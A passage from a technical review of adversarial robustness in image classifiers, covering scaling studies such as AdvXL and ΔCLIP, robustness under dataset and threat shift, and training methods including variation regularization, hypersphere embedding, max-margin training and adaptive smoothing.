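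The best WideResNet from Bartoldson's group scored 73.71%, though it was larger than ViT-L/2 and trained on six times as many distinct synthetic images, of higher quality. A change in network design thus more than made up for a smaller model and less data, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on scale. All of Wu and colleagues' scores come from ordinary CIFAR test images, so they don't directly measure robustness to dataset shift.

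### How AdvXL made a billion pictures affordable

The main obstacle to larger experiments was the compute needed to attack every training picture. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training their largest model in the usual way would have taken about 250 times as much compute as the previous best ImageNet model. Their procedure, AdvXL, reduced this to about 12 times as much.

AdvXL trains a vision transformer in two stages. In the long first stage, the standard recipe shrinks every picture to 112×112 pixels and attacks it with a single PGD step of 4/255. The short second stage uses pictures of 224×224 pixels and three attack steps. Shrinking the pictures saves a lot of compute because the compute a transformer needs depends on the number of patches, which falls from 196 to 49 when each patch is 16×16 pixels.

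The researchers tested these shortcuts on ImageNet with a fairly small transformer, ViT-B/16, and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack at the usual bound of 4/255. Training on full-size images throughout gave 54.5%. Starting with small images gave 52.5% with a quarter of the compute. Keeping the images large but hiding three quarters of the patches took about as much compute as starting small, but gave only 46.5% when they chose the patches at random.

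Weak attacks in the first stage did no harm. Using three attack steps instead of one doubled the computation for that stage, but robust accuracy stayed at 52.5%. The second stage was essential, because without it the network trained on small pictures had a robust accuracy of only 39.3%.

The other obstacle was labels. ImageNet photographs come with one of 1,000 class labels, but web pictures come with captions at best. AdvXL avoids the need for class labels by using part of CLIP, a system OpenAI developed to match pictures with text. CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other does the same for a caption. Training brings the vectors of a picture and its own caption close together and keeps other pairs apart.

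AdvXL takes a text network that has already learned this task and freezes it, so its weights no longer change. The picture network then has to place each attacked picture near the vector for its caption. For a batch of n pictures with captions, half of the loss is:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{\,u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\,u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

Here u_i and v_i are the vectors for attacked picture i and its caption, both of length 1. The product u_i · v_i is larger the more closely they point in the same direction, and τ controls how sharply the model distinguishes good matches from poor ones. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption out of the n in the batch. The other half of the loss uses the probability of the right picture for each caption.

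Suppose a batch has only two captions and τ is 0.1. A picture's product with its own caption is 0.3 and with the other caption 0.1, so the model gives the right caption a probability of 88%. An attack that changes the two products to 0.15 and 0.20 cuts this to 38%. Training then adjusts the picture network to raise the probability again.

The record model, ViT-g/14, has just over a billion parameters. Its training data included ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a filtered collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web pictures. The first stage of training used less compute per picture than the standard recipe because the pictures were only 84×84 pixels, though it used two attack steps instead of one. The model processed 5.12 billion pictures at that size, counting repeats, then 38.4 million at 224×224 and 6.4 million at 336×336. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, up from a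 previous best of 59.6%.

### What data and size each contributed

Wang, Li and colleagues trained a series of models that lets us separate some of the causes of this gain. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are transformers of increasing size. ImageNet-1K is the ordinary ImageNet training set, ImageNet-21K is a larger version with about 13 million pictures, and LAION-400M contains 400 million captioned web pictures. Robust accuracy is again measured against the 20-step PGD attack.

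| Network | Data besides ImageNet-1K | Pictures processed in the first stage (millions) | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 | 0.5 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | none | 256 | 1.7 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | none | 256 | 5.7 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 | 1.7 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 | 3.4 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 | 8.1 | 60.5 |
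| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2,560 | 8.8 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5,120 | 38.6 | 68.2 |

With ImageNet-1K alone, going from ViT-B to ViT-L added 2.2 points, but going from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 with more than three times the compute. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, going from ViT-L to ViT-H added 2.2 points. Larger networks seem to need more data to benefit much from their size.

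More varied data helped even when the amount of training stayed the same. ViT-L gained 1.4 points from ImageNet-21K while still processing 256 million images in the first stage. Tripling that number added another 2.2 points. Because longer training on ImageNet-1K alone had brought diminishing gains, the researchers credit much of the improvement to the larger dataset's variety.

The largest jump was the 7.7 points that ViT-H gained between ImageNet-21K and DataComp-1B. We can't separate its causes, because the dataset grew a hundredfold, the network processed six and a half times as many images, and captions replaced class labels, all at the same time. At the top of the range, increasing model size alone again brought rather little. With the same data and training schedule, the billion-parameter ViT-g used 60% more compute than ViT-H and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 69.8% to 71.0%.

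The experiments also give good reason to distrust conclusions from smaller ones, because the ranking of two designs reversed with scale. On ImageNet-1K, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B was 1.7 points more robust than the transformer ViT-B. When the researchers used the next larger version of each design and added data from LAION-400M, the transformer was ahead by 3.7 points.

Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of saturation in their largest runs, but their series ends at 71.0%. Bartoldson's scaling laws for CIFAR-10 also imply a limit to what scale can achieve, even on in-distribution images.

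### New attacks on familiar pictures

AdvXL trained its models only against ℓ∞ attacks, so their results against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks are evidence about threat shift. An ℓ1 bound limits the total size of the changes to a picture's values. ViT-g had 70.4% robust accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 2 and 46.7% against ℓ1 changes of up to 75. The best earlier results for models trained only against ℓ∞ attacks were 14.2 and 12.9 points lower.

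Both earlier results belong to a ConvNeXt-L from Singh's group. When the test images were enlarged from 224×224 to 320×320 pixels, its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 56.2% against ℓ2 attacks and from 22.2% to 33.8% against ℓ1 attacks. A likely reason is that the larger images have about twice as many pixels, so a fixed ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget allows less change per pixel on average. An ℓ∞ bound limits each pixel separately, and the model's ℓ∞ accuracy rose by only 1.7 points.

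ViT-g finished its training at 336×336, so comparing it with the 224×224 results would have been misleading. The published margins use the 320×320 results, which makes them reasonably fair. Compared with the single model tested at that resolution, ViT-g scored 11.6 points higher on the attack used in its training, and its lead was slightly larger on two attacks it had not trained against. These gains are about as large as supporters of scaling could ask for. However, the two other attacks closely resemble the training attack, and the researchers did not test attacks that recolor or distort a picture.

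They also ran every attack on the AdvXL models, from AutoAttack to the 20-step PGD, on the ordinary ImageNet validation set and none on shifted images. If ViT-g follows Li's linear trend for ImageNet, its 71.0% on that set corresponds to about 29% under dataset shift. It would then lead Swin-L by only five points under shift, compared with 11.4 points on the ordinary set. The published results don't show whether ViT-g does better than that.

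Li's benchmark could answer the question, but RobustBench, its main outside source of models, lacks the most recent large ones. As of May 2026, the downloadable models listed by Croce and colleagues included neither AdvXL nor Wu's transformers. The leaders were Bartoldson's 2024 WideResNet on CIFAR-10, with 73.71%, and a Swin-L on ImageNet, with 59.68%. Other researchers also still use networks of that size. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), published in November, includes Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L among its four high-performing robust ImageNet models.

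### A vision-language model attacked on shifted pictures

The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from ΔCLIP, a model that learned to match pictures and captions under attack from the start. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the model. Two of the four researchers had also worked on AdvXL, and they used a similar recipe. The picture network trained on DataComp-1B in three stages, with larger pictures at each stage and two, three and then four attack steps, while a text network stayed frozen. Half of the captions came from the web, and half were descriptions written by a language model. The run processed about 5.8 billion pictures, counting repeats, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

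ΔCLIP classifies pictures "zero-shot", meaning without training on the particular list of classes. For ImageNet, the researchers wrote a short caption for each of the 1,000 classes, and the model picks the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's. They then attacked 1,000 random pictures from ImageNet and from each of five shifted versions of it, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. The attacks were two strong 100-step versions of PGD, of the kind found in AutoAttack.

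Their comparison includes TeCoA, an earlier robust model. TeCoA starts from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million web pictures without attacks, and adds a short period of adversarial training on ImageNet. The table below shows the version built for attacks of 4/255. The two right-hand columns give, for each shift, the robust accuracy predicted for a model with ΔCLIP's score on ordinary ImageNet and the predicted upper limit. Both predictions come from the lines that Li and colleagues fitted to ImageNet models. All figures are in percent.

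| Test pictures | ΔCLIP, no attack | ΔCLIP, attacked | TeCoA, attacked | Li's line at ΔCLIP's ImageNet score | Predicted upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.8 | 60.0 | 42.5 | – | – |
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 30.6 | 45.1 | 78 |
| ImageNet-R | 91.3 | 81.5 | 41.9 | 26.2 | 49 |
| ObjectNet | 63.3 | 42.9 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 24 |
| ImageNet-A | 46.1 | 21.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 | – | – |

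On ordinary ImageNet pictures, ΔCLIP is about as robust as Swin-L, which lies almost exactly on Li's line for dataset shift as a whole. But ΔCLIP exceeds the linear prediction by 55 points on ImageNet-R, 31 on ObjectNet and 21 on ImageNet-A. On all three, it even scores above the limit predicted for a model with perfect robustness on ImageNet. Only its 4-point lead on ImageNet-V2 is small enough to be mostly chance, since each score is based on 1,000 pictures.

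Li's team used different attacks and a different test procedure, which may account for part of the gap. TeCoA's results give a rough idea of how large that part could be. TeCoA is on the line for ImageNet-V2 but about 26 points above it on ImageNet-R, 7 on ObjectNet and 3 on ImageNet-A. Some of that lead may be a real benefit of CLIP's original training on web pictures. Even if the test procedure explains all of it, subtracting it still leaves ΔCLIP about 30, 25 and 18 points above the line on those three datasets, respectively.

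ΔCLIP and TeCoA can also be compared directly, because both went through the same tests. Their clean accuracy on ImageNet is almost identical, at 74.8% and 74.9%, but under attack ΔCLIP is ahead by 17.5 points on ImageNet, 29.8 on ObjectNet and 39.6 on ImageNet-R. That is 1.7 points on ObjectNet and 2.3 on ImageNet-R for each extra point on ImageNet, compared with only 0.30 and 0.57 among Li's models.

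This could mean that ΔCLIP generalizes better to unfamiliar images, or that fewer of the test images are unfamiliar to it. Drawings and other renditions like those in ImageNet-R are common on the web, so they may be similar to ΔCLIP's training data, even though they are a severe shift for a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The ObjectNet result is harder to explain this way, because few people post pictures of household objects at odd angles in odd places.

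Other results in the same paper support the idea that coverage matters a great deal. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to identify a car's make and model, ΔCLIP has 88.0% robust accuracy, compared with 12.7% for the best earlier robust model. Captioned photographs of cars are common on the web. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ΔCLIP's robust accuracy drops to 5.0%, below the 11.1% of the same earlier model. Its accuracy on EuroSAT is only 37.8% even without an attack.

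Supporters of scale can readily accept this explanation. If a broad enough dataset makes most shifts familiar, more data has solved the practical problem, however models perform on satellite images. But the kind of data matters a lot. Training on fifty million synthetic CIFAR-10 images left BDM on the linear trend, while training on a billion varied web images seems to have raised ΔCLIP well above it.

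ΔCLIP and TeCoA differ in network size, input image size, length of adversarial training and data, so we can't say how much each difference contributed to the gap between them. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that TeCoA's short training on ImageNet made it overfit to that dataset, which would widen the gap. They did not attack ΔCLIP on images with fog, blur or the other artificial corruptions, which make up half of Li's score for dataset shift.

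### Scale without adversarial training

If scale alone made models robust, developers could avoid the extra computation of adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. All were ordinary models, such as ResNet-50, several CLIP models and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions.

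Their attacks differ greatly from those in the rest of this debate. The researchers applied the same kinds of change to every model's pictures, without using any knowledge of the model or searching for its weak points. The changes included random shifts in color and brightness, patterned masks laid over the picture, added objects, the usual artificial corruptions and the renditions in ImageNet-R. A change could be any size, as long as people could still recognize what the picture showed. The attack success rate is the share of pictures a model first classified correctly that it gets wrong after the change.

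Averaged over six categories of attack, the success rate fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. These two figures overlap, because larger models usually train on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they got:

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{pictures})-12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

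In the joint fit, the effect of size barely changed, but the effect of data almost vanished. Over the full range from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, the simple fit implies a reduction of about 13 points, and the joint fit implies only 2. Data quality may explain part of this. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures, had the lowest success rate of all, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much web data came close but didn't beat it.

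The study is good evidence that larger ordinary models hold up better when pictures change in ways not tailored to the model. This kind of robustness is closer to clean accuracy under dataset shift than to robust accuracy. Ordinary training offers almost no protection against gradient-based attacks at any scale yet tried. In tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, OpenAI's CLIP had 0% robust accuracy on ImageNet and on all five shifted versions, despite being trained on 400 million pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues themselves list gradient-based attacks as what to test next.

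They also tried a form of adversarial training on a small scale, fine-tuning three ResNet-50 models on pictures with patterned masks. The models became much more resistant to masks, including those with shapes and angles they hadn't trained on, but not to masks in new colors. Even for such a simple attack, the models learned a narrower defense than a person might have guessed from the training pictures.

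Research on language models likewise suggests that size helps mainly in combination with adversarial training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters by adding a short string to the input. Without adversarial training, larger models were often more robust, but not reliably so. On a spam-detection task, one model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute. They also coped better with a mild threat shift: after training against strings at the end of the text, large models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared nine tenths of the way through, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving.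 But no model was reliably robust when the string appeared at the beginning.

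## The view that new training methods are needed

The argument for new methods starts from the loss in the min-max formula, which covers only pictures from one source, D, and changes from one threat model, S. Training on this loss doesn't reward a network for resisting attacks on pictures from outside D, such as foggy ones, or attacks outside S. If nearly all the models behind the linear trend minimized some version of this loss, the trend may hold only for models trained with it, and a different objective could break it.

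The models in Li's collection give this argument some support. Li and colleagues trained 519 of them, using PGD adversarial training, TRADES and a variant of each. When they removed the weaker models, most of which were their own, R² fell considerably for fog, contrast, frost, glass blur, noise and CIFAR10-R. They attribute the looser fit to the public models' more varied training. The variety of network designs among their own models seemed to matter less. Models therefore seem to deviate more from the line when their training differs, though HAT fell below it.

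The four methods that Li and colleagues consider promising are variation regularization (VR), hypersphere embedding (HE), max-margin training (MMA) and adaptive smoothing (AS).

### Variation regularization

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to the attack used in training should carry over to a stronger one. They split the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a vector, and a final layer that turns the vector into class scores. They then define the variation of h across a threat model N:

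$$V(h,N)=\underset{(x,y)\text{ from }D}{\mathrm{average}}\;\max_{x_1,x_2\text{ in }N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

N(x) contains every version of picture x that the attacker can make, including x itself. Variation is the greatest distance between the features of any two of these versions, averaged over pictures.

Suppose the model trained against S, but the real attacker has a larger set of changes T that includes S. The attacker's best picture in T has features that lie, on average, at most V(h,T) from those of the original. If the class scores change by at most σ per unit of feature distance, and the loss by at most ρ per unit of score, the attack raises the average loss above its value on the original pictures by at most ρσV(h,T). An attacker limited to S could also leave each picture unchanged, so the loss under S is at least as high as the loss on the originals. This gives:

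$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

For example, if ρ = 1, σ = 2 and the variation is 0.1, the stronger attack can raise the average loss by at most 0.2.

The defender doesn't know T and so can't compute V(h,T). Dai and colleagues get around this by assuming that low variation across S implies low variation across T. VR then adds the variation across S to the usual training loss:

$$\min_{w}\;\underset{(x,y)\text{ from }D}{\mathrm{average}}\Bigl(\max_{x'\text{ in }S(x)}L_w(x',y)+\lambda\max_{x_1,x_2\text{ in }S(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Bigr)$$

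The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second term requires an extra search for the two allowed versions of the picture whose features differ most, and λ is the weight on this difference.

The assumption that links S to T may fail for an attack like StAdv, because bending a picture could alter features that small pixel changes barely affect. VR can also lower clean accuracy. A network that gave every picture the same features would have zero variation, but it couldn't classify anything. In Li's tests, a ResNet-18 has 72.9% clean accuracy when trained with VR and 83.4% with plain adversarial training. *Position* (2024), which reviews work on unforeseen attacks, describes the same trade-off, in which stronger regularization improves robustness to such attacks but lowers clean accuracy.

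Dai and colleagues got their best results by combining VR with perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2021. PAT changes S by replacing the limit on pixel changes with a limit on LPIPS, the learned similarity measure used in PPGD and LPA. LPIPS compares two pictures' activations inside a neural network. Slight recoloring or bending can fall within this limit.

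PAT with VR gets 47.8% robust accuracy averaged over Li's six unseen attacks, compared with 43.3% for the best version of PAT alone and 27.9% for plain adversarial training. But two of the six attacks, PPGD and LPA, are hardly unseen for a model trained with PAT. Against the ordinary ℓ∞ attack, PAT with VR gets 29.4%, well below the 49.4% for plain adversarial training.

### Hypersphere embedding

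Pang and colleagues introduced HE in 2020. An ordinary network scores class k by multiplying the image's feature vector z by a weight vector W_k and adding a constant. The product equals |W_k||z| cos θ_k, where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. The network can therefore raise the right class's score by making the vectors longer, without reducing the angle between them.

HE divides both vectors by their lengths, which puts them on the surface of a sphere and leaves only the angle. It also subtracts a margin m from the correct class's score during training:

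$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\,s(\cos\theta_y-m)}}{e^{\,s(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{\,s\cos\theta_k}}$$

The constant s sets the scale of the scores. For example, if there are two classes, s = 15, m = 0.2, and cos θ is 0.6 for the correct class and 0.5 for the other, the correct class would get a probability of 82% without the margin. With the margin, the probability in the loss is only 18%, so training keeps turning the features toward the correct class even though the answer is already right. Attacks during training also become more focused, because they can raise the loss only by turning the feature vector.

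### Max-margin training

Standard adversarial training attacks every picture with the same bound. That may be too much for a picture the network can barely classify and too little for an easy one. Ding and colleagues (2020) designed MMA to adapt the size of the attack to each picture. They define a picture's margin d_w(x, y) as the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, and minimize:

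$$\sum_{i\text{ correct}}\max\bigl(0,\;d_{\max}-d_w(x_i,y_i)\bigr)+\beta\sum_{j\text{ misclassified}}L_w(x_j,y_j)$$

The first sum covers images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. Each image adds to the loss until its margin reaches d_max. The second sum is an ordinary loss, weighted by β, on the images that the model misclassifies without an attack.

To increase a picture's margin, the method searches for the smallest change that fools the model, then trains on the picture with that change. Lowering the loss there pushes the boundary between classes away from the original picture. Suppose d_max is 12/255 and two pictures have margins of 3/255 and 14/255. The method attacks the first with a change of 3/255 and enlarges the change as the margin grows. The second picture's margin already exceeds d_max, so it adds nothing to the loss. If d_max is above the usual bound of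 8/255, the model also trains on changes larger than that bound, which gives it an advantage against Li's 12/255 attack.

### Adaptive smoothing

AS, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines two finished classifiers. One is an accurate standard classifier with almost no robustness, and the other is adversarially trained. If they assign probabilities p_std and p_rob to the classes, the combined output is:

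$$F(x)=\log\bigl((1-\alpha(x))\,p_{\text{std}}(x)+\alpha(x)\,p_{\text{rob}}(x)\bigr)$$

A small mixing network sets the weight α(x) for each picture, using the internal features of both classifiers. It trains on clean and attacked pictures while the two classifiers stay fixed. Its loss penalizes both wrong final answers and failures to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. Ideally, α is low for clean pictures, so that the accurate classifier determines the answer, and high for attacked ones.

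Suppose that, for an attacked picture of a cat, the standard classifier gives 99% to dog and 1% to cat, while the robust one gives 60% to cat and 40% to dog. If the robust classifier has weight α = 0.9, the combined probability of cat is 54%, and the answer is right. With α = 0.5, it is only 30.5%, and the answer is wrong. In general, the standard classifier can't overturn the robust one's answer if that answer's lead over every other class is greater than (1 − α)/α. An attacker can therefore succeed either by fooling the robust classifier or by lowering α.

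### Large gains against unseen attacks

Under threat shift on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report an AER of 16.22 for HE, 10.74 for MMA and 9.41 for AS. Each prediction in the table is the measured score minus the AER. The last column gives the AER of Li and colleagues' comparison model, which was trained with ordinary PGD. All other figures are in percent.

| Method | ID robust accuracy | Predicted under threat shift | Measured | AER | AER of the comparison model |
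|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR | 49.9 | 28.2 | 34.7 | +6.6 | −2.8 |
| HE | 53.8 | 30.0 | 46.2 | +16.2 | −1.9 |
| MMA | 41.9 | 24.4 | 35.1 | +10.7 | −1.3 |
| AS | 69.5 | 37.3 | 46.7 | +9.4 | −1.7 |

These are far larger than the differences of about a point among most models under dataset shift. On the line implied by these predictions, an ordinary model would need about 89% ID robust accuracy to match HE's score under threat shift. HE ranks 70th among the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models in ID robustness but third in overall OOD robustness.

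Most of HE's gain must come from attacks outside the ℓp family. Its score against ℓ∞ changes of 12/255 can't exceed its 53.8% against 8/255, and its score against ℓ2 attacks can't exceed its clean accuracy of 85.1%. Even if it reached both limits, it would need to average 34.6% on the other four attacks to reach its overall average of 46.2%. A ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training averages 19.1% on those four.

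Li and colleagues add that HE, MMA and AS also improve in-distribution robustness, but this depends on which models they are compared with. HE gains only 0.3 points over a PGD model with the same network design. AS is 3.5 points above its comparison model but 1.2 points below BDM, which uses the same WideResNet-70-16 design as the robust half of AS.

MMA's advantage also disappears in the ℓ2 set-up, where the MMA model has 66.1% ID robust accuracy and 16.5% under threat shift. Two other models with nearly the same ID robust accuracy (66.5% and 67.7%) reach 18.3% and 18.6% under threat shift. We therefore can't assume that MMA's ℓ∞ result will generalize, though this doesn't show that the method fails, because the two MMA models differ in more than the threat model.

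### Shifted pictures

All the gains above were measured under attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The results are different under dataset shift. Averaging Li's lines for natural shifts and corruptions gives a prediction of 0.715 × ID − 5.23. For HE, the prediction is 0.715 × 53.84 − 5.23 = 33.3%, and the measured score is 32.4%, or 0.9 points lower. The next table repeats the calculation for the other methods. Because of rounding, the published AERs differ from the calculated gaps by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

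| Method | ID robust accuracy | Predicted under dataset shift | Measured | Published AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HE | 53.8 | 33.3 | 32.4 | −0.7 |
| MMA | 41.9 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| AS | 69.5 | 44.5 | 43.3 | −1.0 |
| VR (ResNet-18) | 48.9 | 29.7 | 31.4 | +1.7 |
| Plain adversarial training (ResNet-18) | 49.4 | 30.1 | 30.2 | +0.2 |

HE, MMA and AS all fall on the linear trend or slightly below it. So an objective that helps greatly against new attacks can still fail to raise robustness on new images above the trend. This makes sense because all three methods still learn robustness only from CIFAR-10 images and change how the model treats them.

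VR is the only one of the four with a gain here, which surprised Li and colleagues because VR wasn't designed for dataset shift. The gain is small but seems real, since a second VR model in the benchmark also has a positive AER, of 1.5. However, VR's clean accuracy under dataset shift is 56.4%, compared with 64.6% for plain adversarial training. Losing eight points of clean accuracy to gain one point of robust accuracy is a poor trade for most uses.

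### How far to trust the scores of HE and AS

New defenses often prove less robust under stronger attacks, as Croce and Hein found when they re-attacked published models. Li's benchmark partly guards against this by excluding defenses that use randomness or run an optimization at test time, because these often look robust only until someone designs an attack for them. Li and colleagues also compared their fast MM5 attack with AutoAttack on shifted images for ten public models, and the scores differed by at most 0.4 points. But the ten did not include HE, MMA or AS, and MMA was one of the two models whose ID robustness MM5 overestimated.

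The threat-shift scores need a different check, an adaptive attack designed for the particular defense. Li and colleagues ran the six unseen attacks with standard settings and report no adaptive versions. HE in particular might weaken some of these attacks without making the classifier more robust. LPA, for example, balances the classifier's loss against a penalty for changing the picture too much. HE limits the range of the class scores, and if that range is small, the penalty has more influence relative to the loss and the attack may produce a weaker change. A tester could check this by rescaling the scores or retuning the penalty.

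The AS result is also odd. BDM is slightly better than AS against the training attack and under dataset shift, but AS is 10.9 points better against unseen attacks, even though its standard classifier should add very little robustness of its own. Perhaps few changes fool both classifiers at once, in which case the gain is real. Or the standard attacks may optimize poorly through the mixing network. An adaptive attack would target both classifiers and α together. The AERs of HE and AS are promising, but they won't be established until both models withstand such attacks.

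### Generalization methods without adversarial training

Existing methods for keeping clean accuracy high under dataset shift give almost no protection against attacks on their own. Li and colleagues tested two of the best methods for corrupted images. CARD-Deck is a collection of compressed networks, and PLAT comes from a 2022 study of how adversarial training can help with corruptions. Under dataset shift, CARD-Deck has 83.5% clean accuracy and PLAT has 80.3%, compared with 64.6% for a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training. However, their robust accuracy under dataset shift is only 0.5% and 0.0%. It is also very low on ordinary CIFAR-10, at 1.0% and 0.1%.

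Zou and Liu (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, found the same for domain generalization, which trains a model on several kinds of picture, called domains, and then tests it on a kind it has never seen. The PACS dataset, for instance, has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. Zou and Liu attacked six of these algorithms on unseen domains with ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. On PACS and two similar datasets, none had more than 3% robust accuracy.

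### One combination that failed

The obvious next step is to add adversarial training. MSD+REx, which Ibrahim and colleagues proposed in 2023, does this by treating types of attack as domains. MSD is a form of adversarial training that combines several ℓp attacks. At each step, it tries a move suited to each type of bound and keeps the one that raises the loss most. REx adds a penalty when the loss is uneven across domains:

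$$\text{total loss}=\underset{i}{\mathrm{average}}\;R_i+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)$$

Here R_i is the average loss in domain i and Var is the variance. If two attacks give losses of 0.5 and 1.5, the variance is 0.25. If both give 1.0, the variance is zero, although the average is the same. The hope is that a model that does equally well against several attacks will do about as well against a new one.

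In Li's tests, MSD+REx had lower robust accuracy than plain adversarial training on the same network design. It scored 26.2% compared with 30.2% under dataset shift, and 26.1% compared with 27.9% under threat shift. Its ID robust accuracy was also lower, at 43.3% compared with 49.4%, which accounts for most of the loss under dataset shift, given the linear trend. Its AER under dataset shift, meaning its robustness above that trend, was 0.5, slightly higher than the 0.2 of plain training.

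This is weak evidence against combining the two approaches. MSD+REx balances the loss across attacks on the *same* pictures, so its penalty doesn't push the network to resist attacks on foggy pictures or paintings. It also trains against several attacks, which tends to reduce robustness against any one of them, with or without REx. Li and colleagues tested only one such model. They suggest treating groups of data as domains instead, as Huang and colleagues did in 2023 for corrupted pictures. The groups might be clear, noisy and dark pictures, each with its own attacks. The penalty would then push the network toward equal robustness across kinds of picture, which is much closer to what we want under dataset shift.

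Learning without labels has also not helped so far. Adversarial contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of a picture, even when an attack changes the copies to make their features differ. Li and colleagues measured 30.1% robust accuracy under dataset shift and an AER of 0.1, almost the same as for plain adversarial training.

### Adversarial training on several domains

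Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, did use kinds of image as domains, though without a penalty like REx's. They adversarially trained ResNet-50 on all but one of a dataset's domains, then ran AutoAttack on images from the held-out domain. The perturbation bound was 2/255, a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10. They trained with both TRADES and a version of PGD training that weights clean and attacked images equally. The table gives robust accuracies in percent.

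| Dataset | PGD, training domains | PGD, unseen domain | TRADES, training domains | TRADES, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 76.0 | 56.7 | 79.9 | 58.0 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 52.3 | 34.0 | 54.5 | 35.8 |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 58.8 | 47.1 | 63.0 | 52.8 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 52.9 | 4.0 | 58.6 | 5.5 |
| CAMELYON17 (tissue samples from hospitals) | 83.3 | 61.0 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

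Much of the robustness carried over, except to images from wildlife cameras in new places. In the most practically relevant test, the model had to detect tumors in images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Robust accuracy there rose from 0.1% with ordinary training to 61.0% with PGD, while clean accuracy fell by only about two points.

On every dataset, the method with higher robustness on the training domains was also more robust on the unseen one. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that improving robustness on familiar data is one way to improve it elsewhere, which resembles moving up a linear trend. But the size of the gain varied widely between datasets. Each extra point of robustness on the training domains came with 0.3 points on the unseen domain for PACS, 1.3 for VLCS and 2.6 for the hospitals. There are only two methods per dataset, and repeated runs vary by about four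 points in the unseen hospital, so we can't tell whether either method lies above a trend.

They also tested guaranteed robustness with randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two classes win shares p_A and p_B of the noisy copies, then no ℓ2 change smaller than R can alter the answer:

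$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.64. On PACS, the average radius R was about 6% smaller in the unseen domain. The drop for the unseen hospital was four times as large, even though tissue images from two hospitals look much more alike than photographs and sketches do. Within PACS, too, a standard measure of visual similarity did not predict how well the guarantees carried over. Photographs were the least similar to the other domains, yet for some kinds of change the guarantees were slightly better on them than on the training domains.

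### What theory adds

Zou and Liu derived two bounds on a model's loss under attack in an unseen domain and based a training algorithm on each. The first bound assumes that the unseen domain is drawn at random from the same pool as the training domains. Under this assumption, the gap between training and test loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of training domains. Halving the gap takes four times as many domains, so the bound is weak when there are only three or four. The algorithm based on this bound, AT, is plain adversarial training averaged over the domains, plus a penalty on large weights.

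Their second bound suits a small number of domains. Let R_P(h) be the average loss of classifier h on attacked pictures from domain P. The adversarial discrepancy between two domains is the largest difference that any classifier of the given type could show between them:

$$d(P,Q)=\max_{h}\,\lvert R_P(h)-R_Q(h)\rvert$$

Leaving out terms that shrink as the number of training pictures grows, the bound for a new domain T is:

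$$R_T(h)\le\frac1t\sum_i R_{D_i}(h)+\frac1t\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_j\,d(D_i,D_j)+d(T,T^*)$$

T* is the mixture of training domains closest to the new domain T, and the λ_j are its weights. The first term is the training loss, the second measures how much the training domains differ from one another, and the third measures how far T is from T*. The third term depends on the choice of domains, not on how well the model fits them.

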